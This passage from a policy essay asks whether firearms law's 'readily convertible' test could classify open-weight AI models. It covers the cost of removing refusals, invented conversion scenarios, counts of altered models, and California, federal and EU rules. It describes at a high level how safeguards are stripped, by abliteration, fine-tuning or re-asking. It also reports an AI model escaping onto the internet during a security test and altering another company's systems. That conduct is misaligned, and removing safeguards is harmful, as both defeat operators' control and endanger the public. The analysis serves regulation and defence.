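| Scope | Share of the weights that change | Poor |
| Feasibility | Share of general ability that the model keeps | Good |

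The time a conversion takes is informative only if the tester states the hardware, because someone who rents more GPUs can often finish sooner. Researchers haven't agreed on a unit either. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing and effort as rival measures of an attack. Steps would be a bad choice for a law because, as the same researchers point out, an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

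Scope is a worse factor for judging model weights. Changing more of a gun usually takes more work, but a computer can change every part of a model in one pass. Abliteration, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* describes it, alters weights throughout the model, so it would count as a sweeping change by scope even though it takes very little time. A regulator could drop scope from the test without losing anything.

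Ease overlaps with time and expertise in ATF's list. A tester could measure ease by counting how many attempts succeed, but failed attempts take little time or money, and an attacker needs only one success. It would be simpler to include failed attempts in the total time and expense.

For expertise, Tse and colleagues provide a usable scale with four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights
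- skilled developers, who have one machine and public fine-tuning tools
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise and computing match a developer's

A conversion test for model weights should be based on the least skilled group that is likely to include somebody willing to share a converted model. Skilled developers are the obvious choice, given the thousands of altered models already online. A regulator copying the firearms cases might test whether an ordinary user could do the conversion, but that would be the wrong test because ordinary users can download a model that more skilled people have converted and published.

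ATF's list doesn't account for this difference between the first conversion and later ones, but European smartcard certification does. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. If the first attacker recovers a master key that opens every card, repeating the attack earns no points. A converted model is much like that master key, so a conversion test should score the effort of the first conversion and treat later ones as requiring none.

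### Tools, data and instructions

Two of ATF's examples show that the tools and instructions that come with an unfinished part can affect how it is classified. An unfinished AR-15 receiver is not a receiver if nobody has begun work on its critical interior and it comes without tools or instructions that would make it easy to finish. An unfinished frame with a template hole already drilled in the right place is a frame, because someone can complete it with common hand tools.

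A developer can make conversion easier by publishing the base model, its training code, a set of harmful questions with answers, or a removal script alongside its weights. The simplest way to account for this is to let testers use everything public, including tools made by other people, and measure the cost of conversion.

Who published the material still matters for deciding what the developer designed. A removal script from the developer is strong evidence of design, while ordinary training code is not. Treating all such code as suspicious would penalize developers for the openness that Casper and colleagues consider essential to safety research. The regulator could also measure the cost of conversion with and without the developer's added material. A drop from $8,000 to $80 with the developer's script would show that the developer had made conversion much easier.

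Earlier models from the same developer may also help a converter. ENISA requires a card's developer to address the threat from "sibling products", which share features with the card under test but have fewer protections, so an attacker can practise on them. An AI developer might similarly have to explain whether a removal method that works on an earlier model also works on the new one.

### Three invented releases

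Suppose the law sets a pass mark of 60 percent on a written biology test, where guessing earns nothing. A conversion counts only if the model keeps 90 percent of its general ability. It is "ready" if skilled developers can do it within a week for at most $10,000 of computing and data. The example below uses invented scores and costs for a small model with 8 billion parameters and two larger models with about a trillion each. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives 975 billion parameters for the larger Inkling model, so a trillion is a realistic size.

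| Release | Score as released | Score with refusals removed | Score after spending the full $10,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ordinary refusals | 2% | 31%, for $10 | 38% | Not covered |
| Near-frontier model, ordinary refusals | 3% | 74%, for $1,500 | Not needed | Covered |
| Near-frontier model, filtered data and ordinary refusals | 3% | 36%, for $1,500 | 49% | Not covered |

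All the altered versions keep at least 90 percent of their general ability. The three models have almost identical scores as released, so a regulator that looked only at those scores would treat them alike.

The small model does not count as readily convertible, even though its refusals are the easiest to remove. Testers remove them in an hour and spend the rest of the money training the model in biology, but it never becomes capable enough to be dangerous. This is the right result, and the test reaches it because it defines the unsafe end state first. A law based only on how easily refusals can be removed would have ranked this model as the most convertible.

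The near-frontier model with ordinary refusals already contains the biology knowledge. Removing its refusals takes the testers three days, including 40 hours on a rented machine with eight GPUs. The machine costs $1,080 at $27 an hour, and the training examples cost another $420. The total of $1,500 is less than a sixth of the permitted budget. The model's score rises from 3 to 74 percent, well above the pass mark. The law covers this model because somebody can readily make it unsafe.

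Removing the refusals costs just as little for the model trained on filtered data, but that model contains much less hazardous knowledge. The testers spend the remaining $8,500 on biology texts and further training, and the score rises no higher than 49 percent. If a second team with a hired biologist later reached 66 percent after two months and $60,000, the verdict would not change, because the work would exceed both the time limit and the budget.

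The filtered model's verdict could also change because, like the models in *Deep Ignorance*, it could still use dangerous information that someone supplied. If the testers gave it a collection of scientific papers and it scored 63 percent, the law would cover it after all, and the conversion would have cost little more than removing the refusals. A realistic test should allow the papers, since a criminal can download them too, but how much they would help is uncertain. Human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. The regulator would have to run the test with and without the papers to find out.

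### Factors, limits or a design standard

The worked examples use fixed limits on skill, equipment, time and money. A legislature could instead list the factors and let officials weigh them, as ATF's rule does, or tell developers how to build a model and protect those who comply.

Tse and colleagues favour something like the open list, with a single overall judgement about where people will deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society could absorb. This suits a company deciding about its own release, and it can take account of facts that no drafter foresaw. As a legal definition, it would bring back the fair-notice problem in the Texas ruling on ATF's factors. Two officials could easily disagree about the filtered model, since removing its refusals takes little effort but restoring its knowledge takes much more.

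Scoring each factor in points would make the weighing more predictable. On ENISA's scale, a smartcard needs 16 points to earn the lowest rating. The near-frontier model with ordinary refusals would score about 7, with two points for work that takes less than a week, two for a proficient attacker and three for specialised equipment. The $60,000 conversion of the filtered model would get five points for taking more than a month, seven for needing experts in two separate fields and three for the same equipment, for a total of 15, still one point short of the lowest rating.

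No published model could score much higher on that scale. The weights are public, one copy is enough to work on, and repeating the attack is free, so those parts of the score are all zero. The other parts can add up to at most 20, the top of the lowest band. (If an attack is wholly impractical, the model counts as highly resistant whatever the points.) A regulator could borrow the method but would need to draw up its own bands.

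Fixed limits are the easiest to apply. A competent laboratory can try to convert a model with $10,000 and report the result, much as a British examiner can try to convert a blank-firing pistol with household tools. Developers would design their models to just pass the test. A fixed limit would also cover more models over time, because $10,000 buys a stronger attack as computing gets cheaper and tools improve. The wider coverage would correctly reflect the greater danger, but it would be hard on developers, who can't recall weights they have already released.

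A design standard would remove much of that uncertainty. It could require developers to filter certain subjects from the training data, run named attacks on the model at a stated budget, and let an outside laboratory repeat the attacks. A developer that did this before release would have a safe harbour. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that release decisions should depend on "concrete, testable safety criteria".

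It is hard to know what the standard should require. The European Union can specify the hardness of a barrier in a blank-firing pistol because engineers know what resists a drill. Nobody has comparable knowledge about model weights. According to Casper and colleagues, no standard procedures exist for testing a model against tampering, and whether data filtering works seems to depend on how the developer does it. A standard based on *Deep Ignorance* would have needed review after Rosati and colleagues' re-test. A uniform standard would also make the developer of the small model pay for filtering that protects nobody.

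The most workable arrangement is probably to have fixed limits determine which models the law covers, with a safe harbour for developers whose models withstand the specified attacks before release. The regulator could then strengthen the attacks for future models without penalising past ones. A new version would need a new test. Tse and colleagues list the changes that should prompt one, including different training data, a new architecture or an added ability to use tools.

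### Does the conversion step sort anything?

The conversion step would barely distinguish between today's models, because almost all of them would fail it. Removing refusals is rarely too expensive, and Hossain and colleagues succeeded against all 21 models they attacked. A regulator could raise or lower the $10,000 limit substantially without changing many verdicts. In the worked examples, both models with ordinary refusals lose them for well under the limit, and their verdicts differ only because one has more knowledge of biology.

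Some developers already assess releases this way. Thinking Machines assumed people would remove Inkling's refusals, so it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested those. They gave no more help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or hacking tasks than existing open models did, and the company published the weights. The company was judging a product it wanted to release, but its reasoning is clear and did not depend on the cost of conversion. Tse and colleagues would likewise recommend full release only if the risk from versions with the refusals removed is also acceptable.

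The conversion test therefore has to distinguish models mainly by the capability step, which separates small models from large ones fairly well but may not separate the leaders from one another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test of practical biological knowledge on which OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Two open models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. If the threshold were set among those scores, a point or two would decide a model's legal status. A threshold well above or well below them would cover none or all of these models, respectively.

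*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open releases, calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may deserve different policies if people can already get a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can put one to use faster. A regulator can therefore use the threshold to choose which models to examine, but needs more information to decide what to do about each.

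The conversion step is useful even if nearly every model fails it, because it justifies testing the stripped version and ignoring the refusals. A regulator could presume that any open model is readily convertible unless the developer shows otherwise, without having to prove it for each one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly proposes that once someone has shown that a system's safeguards can be removed, the system may go up a tier provisionally until its developer supplies evidence of safety. The developer, who benefits from a good result, would pay for the testing, but the regulator would still need outsiders to check that result.

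The better reply is that the test would reward developers who make refusals expensive to remove. If a law's duties depended only on what the weights contain, a company would gain nothing by making its refusals durable, because the dangerous knowledge would count against it anyway. Under a conversion test, durable refusals could exempt the company from those duties altogether. The test would also catch superficial filtering. A model might look harmless because it scores 36 percent once its refusals are gone, but if $50 of further training raised the score to 70 percent, the filtering would have achieved very little. A capability test run after only removing the refusals would miss this.

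A reward motivates developers only if they can earn it. No known method makes a capable model's refusals withstand a determined $10,000 attack, so most companies would reasonably decide not to try. Graduated duties would help. A model that costs $10,000 to convert could face lighter requirements than one that costs $100, and one that costs $100,000 could face lighter requirements still. The tier proposal similarly gives better access terms to systems whose safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

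One person can pay to convert a model and then share the result with everyone. If refusals are the only safeguard, a higher price may therefore only delay conversion, because many hobbyists want a model that doesn't refuse and some would share the cost. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more likely to work. People who publish models with the refusals removed seem mostly to want a model that does what they ask, and few of them have any reason to spend two months and $60,000 restoring its knowledge of pathogens. A criminal who wanted that version would probably have to make it, because nobody else would have put it online.

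## Where does the comparison with firearms fail?

The comparison fails most clearly on copying. Someone has to finish each gun kit separately, but one person can convert a model and let everyone else download the result. Models also differ from guns in when the law can judge them, what people use them for, whether anyone can trace them, and how much danger each additional one adds. It still makes sense to ask how easily someone can convert a model, but these differences change whose effort a law should measure and rule out most of the duties the Gun Control Act (GCA) imposes.

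### One conversion, many users

Every buyer of a gun kit has to finish it, whereas only the first person has to convert an AI model and others can download the result, so the work per user falls with every download. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, counted 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. If that many people each bought a Polymer80 kit and finished it in 21 minutes, as ATF's tester did, they would spend about 5,400 hours in total, and the next buyer would still need another 21 minutes.

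| Cost of the one conversion | Cost per download |
|---|---|
| $6 (Feng and colleagues' slowest removal) | 0.04 cents |
| $200 (Lermen and colleagues' upper figure) | 1.3 cents |
| $10,000 (the limit in the invented test) | 65 cents |
| $60,000 (the invented biology conversion) | $3.88 |

The average exaggerates how popular a typical altered model is. The most downloaded entry, with 20 million, is a base model that Mistral itself published without refusal training, so nobody had to convert it. The ten most popular entries account for at least 43 million of roughly 179 million downloads. One person can also download a model several times. But the cost of conversion per download is low even with far fewer downloads. With only 100, a $10,000 conversion costs $100 per download, less than many people pay for a phone.

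The law should therefore measure how much the first conversion costs and how skilled the people willing to share the result are. There may be few such people. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found at least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face that had published altered models, but 22 of those accounts had produced 31 percent of the models.

Copying also makes a converted model hard to remove. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed so that they run on ordinary hardware. Different people usually made the copies. One account that had published 936 of them later disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies persist elsewhere. (An AI model sorted these entries and nobody checked its work by hand, so the counts are approximate.)

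A defender of the firearms comparison can answer that copying makes regulation before release more urgent. If every user had to remove the safeguards themselves, a regulator could wait to see how many did. This seems right, but making safeguards hard to remove still helps only if it deters everyone who would share the modified model.

Users still have to run the model, which can be expensive. Renting a machine big enough for Kimi K2 costs at least $27 an hour. But a company can also spread that cost over many customers. One commercial service that 10a Labs examined sells access to a smaller altered model for 20 cents per million input tokens.

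### When removal gets cheaper after release

A company that sells gun kits can check each sale against the law and stop selling when the law or the available tools change. The developer of an open-weight model decides only once, when it releases the weights. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, because users have their own copies. Casper and colleagues note that people download that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

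The skill needed to convert a model can drop suddenly. According to 10a Labs, removing safeguards took a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when Weidmann's free tool reduced the job to a single command. People used it to make 132 altered models that month, more than half of the total. Altered models averaged about 338 a month over the following months, up from 89 before, though growing interest in open models probably explains some of the increase. If an examiner had certified in October 2025 that only experts could convert a certain model, the certificate might have been out of date within weeks.

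If a regulator reclassifies a model after its release, the law could forbid further supply of the model while leaving the original release lawful. A better tool for removing safeguards doesn't change what the developer knew when it published the weights, and punishing the developer later would be unfair and wouldn't retrieve any copies. But people can stop offering the weights for download, selling access to the model and publishing new versions, so a law could forbid these acts from the day of reclassification.

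Britain went further with blank-firing pistols by making owners hand them in. This would work badly for a model, because people with copies may not know that they have a newly banned file, and the police would have no list of those people. Tse and colleagues conclude that if a model turns out to be too dangerous after release, the response has to come from others, such as the platforms that host it.

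A regulator could also demand a safety margin at release. Suppose a model's removal cost starts at R, the legal limit is L, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year. The model then stays above the limit for

log(R/L) ÷ log(f) years

A removal cost of $100,000 would fall to a limit of $10,000 in one year if costs drop tenfold annually, or in a little over three years if they halve annually. Nobody knows f for a well-defended model, and the jump in November 2025 suggests that costs don't fall smoothly. The formula is more useful for showing how soon even a large margin may disappear.

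Delaying conversion has some value. By the time an old model becomes easy to convert, newer ones may have overtaken it, and software companies will have fixed many of the flaws it could exploit. Delay helps less in biology, where dangerous knowledge stays dangerous for much longer.

### A model is not a weapon

The Gun Control Act covers only weapons, and a program that people use for homework and medical notes is not a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. An AI law therefore needs a different test to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

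Even converted models often have no obvious purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the software site GitHub that use converted models, and classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. The rest, which include chatbots and document-processing tools, could serve lawful or harmful ends. In the malicious applications, the harmful purpose usually came from added instructions and tools, without further changes to the model.

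Chemicals are a closer comparison. Some substances used in ink or pesticides are also ingredients of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. It also lists particular chemicals for closer control. For AI, the named subjects and pass mark of a conversion test could serve the same purpose as that list.

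The comparison with chemicals fails on quantity, though. An inspector can ask why a small ink company needs fifty tonnes of a chemical, but a single copy of a model can answer one question or a million. The amount of computing used to run the model might partly substitute for quantity, at least for large operations.

Another candidate is American copyright law, which bans trade in tools for breaking copy protection if the maker designed the tool primarily for that, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that. These tests would suit some tools for removing a model's safeguards, and perhaps a converted model that someone advertises to criminals. They would rarely apply to the developer of the original model, the only one who can act before the weights are public.

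Neither comparison gives a complete rule, but the chemical one suggests a way to write one without the word "weapon". As with the AR-15, though, nearly everyone who uses a capable open model uses it harmlessly, so duties on users would burden a great many people in order to reach the very few who do harm.

### Tracing a file and screening its users

Serial numbers let the police trace a recovered gun from its manufacturer to a dealer and then to its first buyer. Background checks stop some people from buying a gun. An AI law that copied the Gun Control Act's definition would need some way to trace a downloadable file and to stop some people from getting it.

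A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights or make the model leave a detectable pattern in the text it writes. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to check whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues report that compressing or fine-tuning a model can make the patterns in its output undetectable, and that combining several kinds of changes can defeat even more durable marks. With current methods, tracing how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons.

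Even a perfect watermark usually wouldn't identify who removed a model's safeguards or who supplied the file. If every copy carries the same mark, the mark works like a gun's make and model. It might show the police only that a converted model on a suspect's laptop came from Meta. A developer could mark each downloader's copy differently, which would be closer to a serial number. But once one downloader reposted their copy, thousands of later users would have copies with that person's mark.

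Developers have also tried screening. Meta offered its first LLaMA only to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Screening works better as a temporary step. In an account that Z.AI helped write, Tse and colleagues report that the company let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start, but the screening ended when the weights were published.

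For the largest models, the closest equivalent to a gun shop may be the company that rents out the computers, because it could check a customer who wants to run a converted model at scale. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where they can be subject to legal demands. Checking data centre customers does nothing about small models, and 41 percent of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops.

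Websites and licences have done little screening so far. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only about 17 percent of the altered models under its content policy. Developers can forbid harmful uses in their licences but struggle to enforce those terms. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

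Gun controls can be evaded too. Criminals file off serial numbers and buy stolen guns, yet Congress still requires serial numbers and sales records. But most guns start out with both, while a model normally passes from one computer to another with neither. An AI law could therefore borrow the GCA's definition but hardly any of its duties. It would have to rely on steps a developer can take in advance, such as testing a converted version, warning defenders and releasing the model in stages.

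### How far open models trail closed ones

A model can be easy to convert and still add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. NTIA's measure of marginal risk also excludes weights that are already public and covers only the risk that future releases would add.

How much a release adds depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them on a common index of general ability. For each open model, he counted the days since the first publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and grew by one day each day after that. Raschka notes that companies may have had stronger private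 models earlier, so the true gap could be larger.

Most other estimates of the lag are a little longer. The research group Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open model, released in June, matched a closed model from the previous December in general ability and one from February in hacking.

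Researchers have studied hacking most closely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag behind the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the next version, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, while the best closed models scored 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

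| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

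The 93-day figure is not a reliable estimate for hacking. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so the model's general score may overstate how well it hacks. None of these studies measured biology either.

### What does a converted model add?

A converted open model adds risk even if closed models are more capable and can also be misused, because a company can detect and stop misuse of a closed model but not of a private copy of an open one. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities arrive without safeguards. By AISI's figures, the lag is about half a year, which gives a hospital with old computers little time to prepare.

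For hacking, however, most of the added risk seems to come from releasing the model rather than converting it. AISI's testers found that safeguards barely impeded them on the open models they tried. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

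*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the sceptic's view. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed many people in April, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming. Lambert also notes that a criminal using the Firefox attack would still need to get victims to visit a malicious website.

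Lambert is right that a working attack is only one step towards harm. But a month or two without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk. The wave of flaws in October is weak evidence too, because people can also find flaws with closed models. The added risk in hacking is real, but nobody has measured its size.

NTIA's focus on future releases weakens the case for restricting individual models. Ergo scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, and anyone can already download Kimi, so an American rule that blocked only Ergo would take very little general ability away from a criminal. The same reasoning would excuse each later model that is only slightly more capable than the last, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says small risks could add up this way. If twelve successive releases each raised the risk by 5 percent, the total would rise by about 80 percent. NTIA also cautioned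 that having one unsafe model available doesn't make it wise to release another.

The added-risk objection is therefore a strong argument against banning a model that is less capable than those already available. It is a much weaker argument against requiring its developer to test a converted version, because testing is how anyone would find out whether the model adds risk.

### What people gain from open weights

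A gun kit mostly benefits its buyer, while an open model can help people who never download it. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run an open model on their own machines to search for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a few suppliers.

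Open weights also help smaller companies compete. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights would let other companies host the model. Customers can also benefit from lower prices, but attackers pay less too. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

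Economists have not reliably estimated how much open models add to the economy. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but that figure is for ordinary software, and open models might add much more or much less.

A staged release would preserve much of the research benefit, because a developer can give vetted researchers the weights early, but it would not preserve the benefit to privacy. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model. The clinic needs its own copy of the weights to do this, as does a criminal who wants to avoid being watched.

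## How do AI laws and proposals treat safeguards that users can remove?

Most of the main AI rules in California, the European Union and Washington classify models by how much computing their developers used to train them, and none classifies them by how easily someone can remove their safeguards. The amount of computing roughly indicates a model's abilities but doesn't measure its safeguards. Several rules still cover more than the published version of a model in some way, and a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 went the furthest in doing so.

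### From "easily modified" to a voluntary review

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) came closest to the Gun Control Act's wording. It defined "dual-use foundation models" to include large models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model counted even if its developer had given it safeguards against those uses. The order didn't say how much time, money or skill an "easy" modification could take, and the question never came up in court. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the order's reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* records.

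The same order commissioned NTIA's 2024 report on open models. NTIA advised the government to monitor these models without restricting them yet, and to prepare to act if their abilities grew.

That advice followed partly from what NTIA counted as a risk in its *Background* chapter. The chapter compared open models with closed ones and future releases with past ones. It also excluded any risk that smaller models pose equally, and its example of smaller models was those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many of the altered models that people download are below that size. Excluding them is defensible, because small models usually know less, but it means that NTIA's conclusion has little bearing on the models that people most often convert.

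NTIA also saw a weakness in waiting for evidence. Most research on what open models can do uses models that developers have already released, so a government might learn that a restriction was necessary only after the model was released. Monitoring would then help the government only with later models.

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it has published little about the programme. MacCarthy reported in August that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributed this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He also called the programme "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. MacCarthy was arguing for a policy change, and the programme's actual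 terms may differ from his account.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the exclusion works as he describes, publishing the weights would exempt 1.2 from a review that a closed version would face. That seems backwards, because a company can repair or withdraw a closed model after a bad result. Reviewers could remove the open model's safeguards themselves and test what is left, though critics have a fair point that reviewing the safeguards is pointless once users can remove them.

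### California's bill on modified models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, dealt directly with modified models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It gave developers duties concerning each "covered model derivative", a term that included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some modified copies. Its definition of a modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model".

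Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol that included tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. Critical harm meant disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

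The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill in AGORA's database of AI laws, required the developer to take reasonable care before release to add safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from causing such harm. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Suppose a developer's testers removed a model's refusals for $1,500 and found that the altered version could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the developer published the weights anyway, it would have struggled to show reasonable care under SB 1047. The bill could therefore have reached much the same result as a conversion test without requiring anyone to measure the cost of conversion. But it named no budget, tools or skill level, so a court would have had to decide which modifications a reasonable developer should expect.

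In other respects, the bill was milder than its reputation. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Developers had to be able to shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, but not copies on other people's computers.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, the legislators evidently wanted the original developer to remain responsible, but their clause described a copy fine-tuned with less than that amount of computing at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the clause didn't make a model fine-tuned for $200 a derivative, while a model altered by abliteration, which involves no further training, probably was one. A court might have corrected the error, but a developer's lawyers would certainly have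 raised it.

### Why open-model developers objected

Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wrote to the bill's author on 8 August 2024, before the final amendments (Mozilla, 2024). They objected that developers would have to identify tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, even for derivatives. They thought this difficult or impossible to do responsibly. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't give an assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note.

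The objection to "reasonable assurance" was sound, and the version of the bill that passed required "reasonable care" instead. The comparison to a word processor is weaker, because a kidnapper can write a ransom note by hand, whereas the bill addressed harm that the model had caused or materially enabled. A developer would have needed to foresee only that somebody would remove the model's refusals, which is close to certain for a popular model, and not what each user would do.

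Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* coverage made the more practical objection that the bill didn't say which features or guardrails would protect a developer from liability for other people's harmful modifications, so developers would probably keep their models closed. This is the hardest objection to answer. Since a determined attacker can overcome a model's refusals, the developer of a truly dangerous model could have complied only by not publishing it. The bill's supporters could accept that, but the developer of a borderline model had no specified test to pass and would have had to guess how a court would view its decision.

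The cost threshold was also a problem. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, written about an earlier version of the bill, pointed out that computing gets cheaper quickly, so one company could train a model for just over the limit and face regulation indefinitely, while a competitor could train a similar one for less six months later and face none. The $100 million threshold was still in the bill when it passed.

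Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention open weights or derivatives, so the veto is poor evidence that California rejected making developers answer for modified models.

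### What SB 53 kept and dropped

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million test. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. Before deploying a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. The risk is catastrophic if there is a foreseeable and material chance that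 the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Developers deploy a model partly by letting people modify it, so the natural reading of SB 53 is that they should assess the modifications they can foresee, including safeguard removal. But the law doesn't state this explicitly, and it lets each company design its own assessment, so a company could test only the version it publishes. If the company then cited refusals it knew anyone could remove as proof that the model was safe, it would run some legal risk, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

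SB 53 has no equivalent of the rules on derivatives and does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that it also lacks the "kill switch" and the outside audits in earlier proposals. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, according to the bill's history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page.

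Some of SB 53's requirements fit open models poorly. Large developers must explain how they secure "unreleased model weights", which no longer matters once they publish the weights. They must report an "unauthorized" modification of the weights if it leads to death or injury, but a person who removes the refusals from an openly licensed model usually has permission to modify it. The developer would have to report such a case only if it fell into another reporting category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. The person who removed the safeguards has no duties under SB 53, because a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, the full amount of computing power that defines a frontier model.

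The legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and that providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

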